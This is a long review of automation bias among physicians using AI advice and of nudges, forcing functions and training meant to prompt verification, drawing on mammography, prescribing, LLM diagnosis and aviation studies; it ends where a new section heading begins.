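# Nudges that prompt physicians to verify AI suggestions: design options and evidence

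## Automation bias in physicians, and what counts as a nudge to verify

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it among clinicians who read computer interpretations of electrocardiograms, prescribe drugs with software alerts, look at scans marked by an AI, or ask a large language model (LLM, the type of system behind ChatGPT) for a diagnosis. Designers of medical software have tried to counter it by changing how the advice reaches the physician, for instance by adding a reminder to check, showing a confidence figure, or withholding the advice until the physician has given an answer. People often call all such changes nudges, but some are closer to rules, and the difference matters to busy physicians.

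The usual definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues, as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on AI in hiring. It says that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning as a mental shortcut. The bias therefore lies in how the physician reached the answer, whether or not the answer was right. A physician who accepts correct advice without reading it has the bias, while one who studies the case carefully and still agrees with a wrong suggestion arguably does not. Experimenters can rarely observe the reasoning, so they count errors.

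A commission error is following wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme to read the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In the 14 cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell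 from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases. The sample was very small and the researchers included a high proportion of AI mistakes in the test set, so the 32-point drop should not be taken as an estimate for an ordinary screening clinic.

False marks did no comparable harm in that study. When the AI had marked something in a woman without cancer, readers correctly cleared her 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers concluded that vendors should work hardest on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss a false mark. A nudge that appears only beside an AI suggestion cannot help with those missed cancers when the AI makes no suggestion.

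### Why the check gets skipped

People often skip even an easy check. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine prescribing scenarios on simulated hospital software. Each scenario contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some, the software gave no alert for that drug and falsely flagged a safe one instead. Students then missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% when they had no alerts, and left out the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4%. The alert contained a link to a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

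Automation bias arises partly because checking takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion, because doing so is tiring, and instead act on a general view of how competent the system is. The effort depends on the task. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in moments, but checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers this difference as a possible reason why AI has helped physicians more with image reading than with open-ended diagnosis, and labels it an untested hypothesis. Time limits, payment that rewards speed, and long shifts also discourage checking.

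Physicians also have less reason to check advice that is usually right. If a system errs once in twenty cases, nineteen of every twenty checks take time and find nothing, so a busy physician learns to check less. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. Accepting advice also improves accuracy on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an LLM's answer with its cited sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. These 23 errors are hard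 to prevent because a physician who usually deferred to the LLM would still have been more accurate overall.

People who have been told that an AI is accurate can also fail to notice when it gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

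LLMs may make automation bias harder to avoid because they state wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones. The editors of NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, call this a "fluency trap". The worry is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias more likely. The nearest evidence concerns citations. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer and the LLM then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the LLM's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomise the citations, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may simply have been subtler. The study required physicians to read and rate the sources,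 so they did check the advice, but they checked it against evidence that the same system had selected.

Lyell and colleagues mention a finding from outside medicine that some people follow wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". Thus, a nudge that gets a physician to open the chart does not ensure that the physician will notice the AI's error.

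### How much wrong advice costs

The most direct measurement of automation bias in physicians using an LLM comes from Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, run between June and August 2025 and later published in NEJM AI. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes (written patient cases) and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference material. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

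Twenty-two of the physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Errors planted in AI advice to test whether users catch them are called seeded errors. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, describes the ones in this study in its registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, as subtle but clinically significant, and as errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

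Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, using a rubric that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with seeded errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with seeded errors, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

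The loss on an individual bad recommendation was probably larger than these averages, since half the advice in the seeded group was sound and some physicians never opened any of it. Both groups had AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and can't tell us whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Sánchez adds that no untrained physicians took part, so we can't tell from these figures how much the 20 hours of training helped, though it clearly did not make physicians immune to bad advice. The scores arguably show the effect of bad information rather than automation bias itself, which affects what a nudge should aim to change. Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

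Before LLMs, the most quoted figures came from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and guiding follow-up care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

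| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years on the job, got fewer than half the cases right. Inexperienced readers were also much more likely than more experienced readers to follow a suggestion that rated a finding as more suspicious than it was.

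These differences are too large to carry over to a clinic. The study used no real AI, and no patient depended on the readings. Thirty per cent of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept in a working product. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The study does show that long experience reduces the effect without eliminating it. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch proposed showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its suggestions and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

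### From a label to a block

Any screen that shows AI advice already steers the person reading it. If the suggested diagnosis sits at the top in large type and the laboratory results are two clicks away, the layout favours acceptance, even if nobody intended it to. Behavioural scientists call this arrangement of options and information the choice architecture. A nudge is a change to it that steers a decision while leaving every option open and easy to take. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, describe it as changing behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", a definition quoted in *Neonatology in Austria*, an essay on ethics in newborn intensive care. A nudge to verify steers the physician, but medical writing on nudges often concerns doctors steering patients. *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives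 on Nudging in Communication*, for example, reports interviews about this practice with 54 intensive-care physicians, most of whom raised ethical concerns.

Hospitals already steer physicians this way in their record software. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers 24 nudges that did not interrupt the user, 19 of which improved the delivery of care. Most often, designers changed a default, the option that applies if the user changes nothing. For example, *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes how some hospitals in the state, where the law limits opioid prescriptions, had the software fill in a supply of three, five or seven days.

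That record is encouraging, but it does not apply directly to nudges to verify. The designer of an opioid default knows which choice is better and steers physicians towards it, whereas the designer of a nudge to verify does not know whether the AI's advice is right in a given case. If the designer knew, it would make more sense to correct the advice. The nudge therefore has to prompt physicians to check the advice without favoring an answer. Warning signals that vary from case to case come closest to suggesting an answer, and the Pakistani group tested one in 2026, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

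Some designs go further and use a cognitive forcing function, a required step meant to make the user think before accepting advice. Medicine had these before AI, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the requirement that a doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in a study of lay volunteers, who had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a pictured meal with a better one. In one version, the volunteers chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. The clinical equivalent is the physician-first order, in which the physician records an answer before seeing the AI's. In the AI-first order, the physician sees the AI's answer before giving one. In another version, volunteers had to wait 30 seconds. In the mildest version, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button, so nothing was strictly compulsory, and the researchers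 called it a light form.

A hard stop is a software block that prevents the user from continuing until a condition is met. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that some hard stops lift after the user does extra work, such as calling a pharmacist or a specialist. The only stronger measure is for the hospital to remove the option from the ordering system.

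| Design | What the physician must do | Cost of going straight on | Nudge or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label: "AI advice may be wrong" | Nothing | None | Nudge |
| Confidence figure or colour beside the advice | Nothing | None | Nudge |
| Default: answer field left empty, or advice hidden until requested | Type, or click to see the advice | Seconds | Nudge |
| Pop-up to acknowledge | Click once | A second or two | Nudge, just about |
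| Own answer first, timed wait or written reason | Complete the step | Seconds to minutes, every time | Rule about procedure; every answer stays open |
| Hard stop | Meet the condition | The order waits | Rule |
| Option removed | Choose something else | Not possible | Rule |

A prompt to verify stops being a nudge when it is no longer easy to skip. A compulsory 30-second wait is therefore a mild procedural rule, because a physician who consults an AI forty times a day would spend twenty minutes of that day waiting. It might still count as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's wording, since it forbids nothing and costs no money. The wait doesn't block the decision itself, because afterwards the physician can accept, reject or ignore the advice. The terms also overlap. "Cognitive forcing function" describes a purpose and "hard stop" describes a mechanism, so a box that holds up an order until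 the physician enters a reason is both.

Published studies define "soft stop" and "hard stop" differently, so they are better compared by what the physician had to do and how long it took. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software meant to cut needless scans, a soft stop is an alert that prompts for a reason before the order goes through. In the North Carolina study, a soft stop is an alert the prescriber can close without deciding anything, and an alert that requires a response is a hard stop. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* applies "hard stop" both to an alert that needs a click and to a true restriction.

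A designer makes these decisions in roughly this order. The first is which wrong advice the physician should catch, and how much right advice the hospital will accept being rejected as a result. The designer then considers the light measures, reminders and training, and after those, whether a confidence signal is accurate enough to show. Next, the designer decides whether the physician or the AI answers first, which steps are compulsory, and what the software does when the physician changes nothing. The system is tested with seeded errors before release and monitored for as long as it is in use.

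## Setting the goal: catching wrong advice without losing right advice

A physician who checks AI advice more closely will usually reject more of it, including some that was right. This makes more checking a poor target for a nudge. A hospital could increase rejections by telling its staff that the AI is bad, but its patients might be worse off.

The rejection rate alone is a poor measure of whether physicians are using an AI well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have grown complacent, or learned that the AI was usually right when it flagged a clot. Some of their disagreements with the AI were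 probably mistakes. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both radiologist and AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, so 54% isn't an error rate.

The better target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, adds that people must be able to tell the two apart, so a physician who accepts every suggestion in a week when the AI makes no mistakes has only been lucky. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. According to *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, over-reliance wastes the doctor's knowledge and under-reliance makes the AI useless.

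If people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can measure how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two scores for this. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person started right and the AI was wrong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did so in 31 of 48 such cases, or 65%. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person started wrong and the AI was right. A nudge that raises self-reliance and lowers AI-reliance by the same amount has only made physicians more likely to keep their first answer, whether or not it was right.

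Both scores leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when the AI and the human disagree, since it's impossible to tell whom the person followed when they agree. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that even this rate is not enough on its own, because the same level of reliance can go with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right nine times in ten. A physician who overrules it in one case out of ten will be 100% accurate if those cases are the AI's mistakes, and 80% accurate if the AI was right in all of them.

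Designs that reduce over-reliance often increase under-reliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions that did not study physicians, compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that only offered analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. The AI that only offered analysis reduced both, but only when the AI's performance was poor.

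In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani group that ran the 2025 seeded-error trial now describes a similar aim, trust calibration, which means that physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. There is no established way to achieve this. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a trust-calibration exercise on physicians who used an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, and found no significant change in their accuracy. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 reported clinicians whose trust matched the AI's competence, and three of those also reported over-reliance or a related bias.

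### Automation bias or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect in the 2025 trial resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. A wrong laboratory value would also lead doctors to wrong diagnoses, but nobody would call those doctors biased towards laboratories. They also argue that whether a physician should defer to an AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it depends on how well the physician and the AI each perform the task.

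The best evidence for their view of the trial comes from an experiment that changed only the label on the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but followed it just as often.

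Wrong suggestions from people do not always mislead, though. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a small study in which medical interns diagnosed six written cases with referral letters. Some letters contained the general practitioner's suggested diagnosis, which was right or wrong. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored an average of 0.46 out of 1 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a right one and 0.51 with a wrong one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both kinds of suggestion led the interns to consider fewer diagnoses. In earlier experiments, wrong information misled experienced physicians as well as students.

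Some evidence also suggests that physicians treat advice differently when it comes from a machine. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same X-rays, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as AI advice. The label can therefore affect how much they use advice, but the experiment can't show over-reliance because it included no wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the effect of the source as unsettled and cites research in which people penalised machines more heavily than human experts for the same error rate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, but a colleague's opinion might have the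 same effect if it came first.

Omission errors are probably the strongest evidence of automation bias. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed a dangerous drug more often when prescribing software gave no alert for it than when they worked unaided, even though the software had made no false statement. The students had the same patient details and drug reference with or without the software, which suggests that they searched less when they had it, although silence from a usually reliable checker is also information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Only the second reason depends on the advice coming from a machine.

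This disagreement affects what a nudge should contain. If the AI label causes the harm, reminding physicians that AI makes mistakes might help. If any plausible wrong statement would cause the same harm, physicians need a quick way to check the statement itself, such as a link to the laboratory result that contradicts it. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the same errors as coming from an AI or from a colleague, and by including a group that receives no advice.

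The medical reference company epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI. Medical Economics reports that a JAMA essay of August 2026 concluded that on tasks where AI alone is consistently better than people, it also beats the human-AI pair. On such tasks, a nudge that gets physicians to overrule the AI more often is likely to do harm, unless they overrule it when it is wrong.

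### The net effect of a nudge

A short calculation shows when a nudge helps. Let p be the share of AI advice that is right. The nudge makes physicians reject an additional share c of the wrong advice and an additional share d of the right advice. Rejecting advice here means setting it aside and working out an answer, which may match the advice. A physician who rejects advice reaches the right answer with probability s_w if the advice was wrong and s_r if it was right.

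Wrong advice makes up a share 1 − p of all cases. The nudge leads physicians to reject an extra fraction c of it, and they then find the right answer in a fraction s_w of those cases. Without the nudge they would have accepted the advice and been wrong, so the gain is (1 − p) · s_w · c. Right advice makes up the remaining share p. Physicians now reject an extra fraction d of it, and a fraction 1 − s_r of those answers turn out wrong. The loss is p · (1 − s_r) · d. Thus:

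Change in accuracy = (1 − p) · s_w · c − p · (1 − s_r) · d

Suppose, for illustration, that a nudge leads physicians to reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and only 4 points more of the right advice, so c = 0.20 and d = 0.04. Most designers would be pleased with that effect. Suppose also that s_w = 0.6 and s_r = 0.7, with s_w lower because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

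| Share of advice that is right (p) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors introduced per 1,000 cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 6 | +5.4 points |
| 0.70 | 36 | 8.4 | +2.8 points |
| 0.90 | 12 | 10.8 | +0.1 points |
| 0.95 | 6 | 11.4 | −0.5 points |

The same nudge adds 5.4 points when half the advice is wrong but almost nothing when a tenth is wrong. With these values, the nudge does harm once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time.

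Trials usually include a lot of wrong advice because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough errors. The share of wrong advice ranged from a quarter in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues to half in the seeded group of the 2025 trial. A hospital can't apply the accuracy gain from such a trial to its own clinics, but it can insert its own estimate of p if the researchers report c and d separately instead of only overall accuracy.

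The calculation also shows how selective a nudge must be to do more good than harm. The ratio c/d must exceed p(1 − s_r) / ((1 − p)s_w). With the values above, that threshold is 0.5 when half the advice is right, 4.5 when 90% is right and 9.5 when 95% is right. At p = 0.9, raising d from 0.04 to 0.05 is enough to turn the gain into a loss, and a trial with a few dozen physicians can't reliably distinguish a four-point fall in acceptance from a five-point one.

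On a yes-or-no question, a physician who overrules wrong advice is always right and one who overrules right advice is always wrong, so s_w is 1 and s_r is 0. The example nudge would then gain 8 points at p = 0.5 and lose 1.6 points at p = 0.9. In open-ended diagnosis, s_r can be above 0 because a physician who ignores right advice may still reach the same diagnosis, and s_w can be below 1 because a physician who spots a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The relative performance that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu emphasise therefore affects the calculation through s_w and s_r as well as p.

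The table assumes that physicians respond to the nudge the same way however often the AI is wrong, but long experience of right advice could teach them to ignore the prompt. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested a short version of this with 38 residents (doctors in specialist training). Half evaluated four correct diagnostic suggestions and then four incorrect ones, and half did the reverse. The researchers expected the run of correct suggestions to make residents accept more of the incorrect ones, but the two groups scored the same. However, four cases are very few compared with months of daily use, and the radiologists in the pulmonary embolism rollout did reject fewer findings over time.

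A hospital also needs to decide what counts as right advice before it can estimate p. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. The share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the review was. A vendor that reports 95% accuracy may have ignored every error it considered minor. The hospital should use one standard throughout, because the same nudge may look selective if only dangerous errors count but poor if trivial ones count too.

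### Time and harm

A nudge also takes time. Suppose the nudge in the table adds 30 seconds to every case. When half the advice is wrong, it produces one additional right answer for every 19 cases, or about nine minutes of physician time. At p = 0.9, each additional right answer takes about 830 cases, or nearly seven hours. A prompt that appears only on risky cases would take much less time, provided the software can identify them.

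Counting every error equally can also mislead, because ordering an unnecessary blood test does less harm than missing sepsis. A designer can multiply the gain in the formula by the average harm of the errors corrected, and the loss by the average harm of the errors introduced. At p = 0.9, the example nudge corrects 12 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces about 11, so the result depends on these weights. The nudge is clearly worthwhile if the corrected errors are twice as harmful as the new ones, but it does more harm than good if the new errors are twice as harmful.

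*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the AI didn't recommend. Prompting physicians to look for what is missing would therefore address more of the severe errors than prompting them with "Is this recommendation correct?", which directs attention to what the AI has listed. It would probably also take them longer to answer.

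### When physicians already give the AI too little weight

On average, radiologists trusted AI too little in the largest experiment to test whether they trust it too much. Nudges to verify are usually based on the opposite assumption. The experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The AI's mistakes were all real, because the researchers did not insert any.

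The researchers used three versions of the experiment because each had a different weakness. In one, 159 radiologists read a different set of patients under each of the four combinations of information. In another, 33 radiologists read the same patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read each case without the AI and then again with it. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

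The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 15 types of finding from the same experiment and also found that accuracy barely rose, from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it.

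The average effect is close to zero because gains and losses nearly cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would have confidently ruled out a finding without it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The comparison uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and takes their logarithm so that separate pieces of evidence can be added:

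log odds after seeing the AI = w_AI · (log strength of the AI's evidence) + w_own · (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give the AI's result and their own reading a weight of 1 each. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20% likely, and the AI's result is nine times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. If the two judgements were independent, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

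The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. If both are based on the same faint shadow, the AI's result adds less than a separate test would, and treating it as independent counts the shadow twice. In 22.5% of the readings, the AI's prediction supported one decision when taken as independent evidence and the opposite decision once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate. They made this mistake even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

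These findings do not rule out automation bias as other studies use the term, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight on average and still accept a particular wrong prediction without checking. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Martin found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. The experiment used an academic image-reading system, first published in 2019, that displayed probabilities, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to generative AI.

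Still, the experiment is a strong argument against nudges that add doubt to every piece of advice. Radiologists who already underweight good predictions would reject more of them, raising d, and would still count the same evidence twice. If such a nudge made radiologists ignore the AI completely, they would be about as accurate as before, and the hospital would have paid for an AI that didn't help. A more useful design would encourage scrutiny when the AI is uncertain and discourage overruling when it is confident and has a good record on similar cases. For some groups of physicians, a nudge to accept more advice may improve accuracy the most.

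Agarwal and colleagues propose a more radical solution, to decide case by case who makes the diagnosis. They calculated the best allocation of cases for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, given how radiologists actually used the AI. Even when a missed diagnosis was very harmful, the best allocation involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist working with the AI.

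## Reminders, warnings and training that tell physicians to check

A hospital that isn't ready to decide case by case who makes the diagnosis can take a much easier step and ask physicians to check the AI's advice. It can print a reminder under every piece of advice, show a warning at login, or run a short class on how AI goes wrong. These measures don't change the AI and add almost no time to each case. Researchers tested all of them in aviation long before hospitals had LLMs.

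### The "Verify" experiment

The most direct test of a reminder used a single word. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew four simulated flights on a computer, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They had to track a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and press another whenever a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and gave a directive for each. The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right. Students could therefore check a directive by glancing at another part of the same screen.

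The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, for instance by reporting a gauge in the red when it wasn't. Each crew therefore had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that it could check directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that it must. They told the third group to verify every directive, and taught it that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent both.

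Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a significant difference to either kind of error. Crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives (commission errors) and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors). Only the training had an effect, and it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews told that they could check averaged 3.84 commission errors and those told that they must check averaged 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Crews taught about automation bias averaged 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in a journal article on the experiment.

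Since the second and third groups both had orders to verify, the improvement from 3.31 to 2.59 errors probably came from the explanation. The improvement was modest, and students who had just learned about this exact mistake still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. The result for the prompt is also less certain than it looks. Scores among the 48 crews with the prompt and the 48 without varied so much that the experiment could not reliably detect a benefit smaller than about one error out of six.

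The prompt could not help with omission errors because it appeared beside directives, and unannounced events had none. The lesson covered omission errors but did not help with them either. One likely reason is that avoiding them required students to keep scanning every gauge and the map for the whole flight while steering, whereas avoiding a commission error only required looking at one gauge at a known moment.

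In an earlier experiment in the same report, Skitka gave 40 of 80 students a similar aid. It gave the right directive 94% of the time. The students underestimated this at 82%, yet still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Reminding the students with the aid that it could be wrong would have added nothing to what they already believed, and would not have given them what they needed, which was to know when it was wrong.

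### Pilots who felt accountable

Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center in which professional pilots flying in crews of two also showed automation bias. No pilots flew alone, so the study could not show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

Another way to try to encourage checking is to tell people that they will have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens. They varied how much accountability they imposed on the pilots in simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors. The level of imposed accountability made no significant difference to performance.

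The researchers then grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots, though these may well be the same pilots.

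This second result is a correlation, because pilots weren't randomly assigned to feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who knew they had checked may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. The pilots' accounts weren't fully reliable either, since some pilots, when describing their decisions, "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

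Imposed accountability, the part of the experiment that could show cause and effect, had no significant effect. Perhaps the researchers' demands did not make the pilots feel more accountable, or perhaps feeling accountable doesn't lead to checking. Either way, the study gives little support for putting a line such as "You are responsible for this decision" on a hospital screen. It also weakens the case for Dratsch's proposal to reduce automation bias in mammography by making radiologists feel accountable, unless someone finds a way to produce that feeling.

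### Warnings and lessons in medicine

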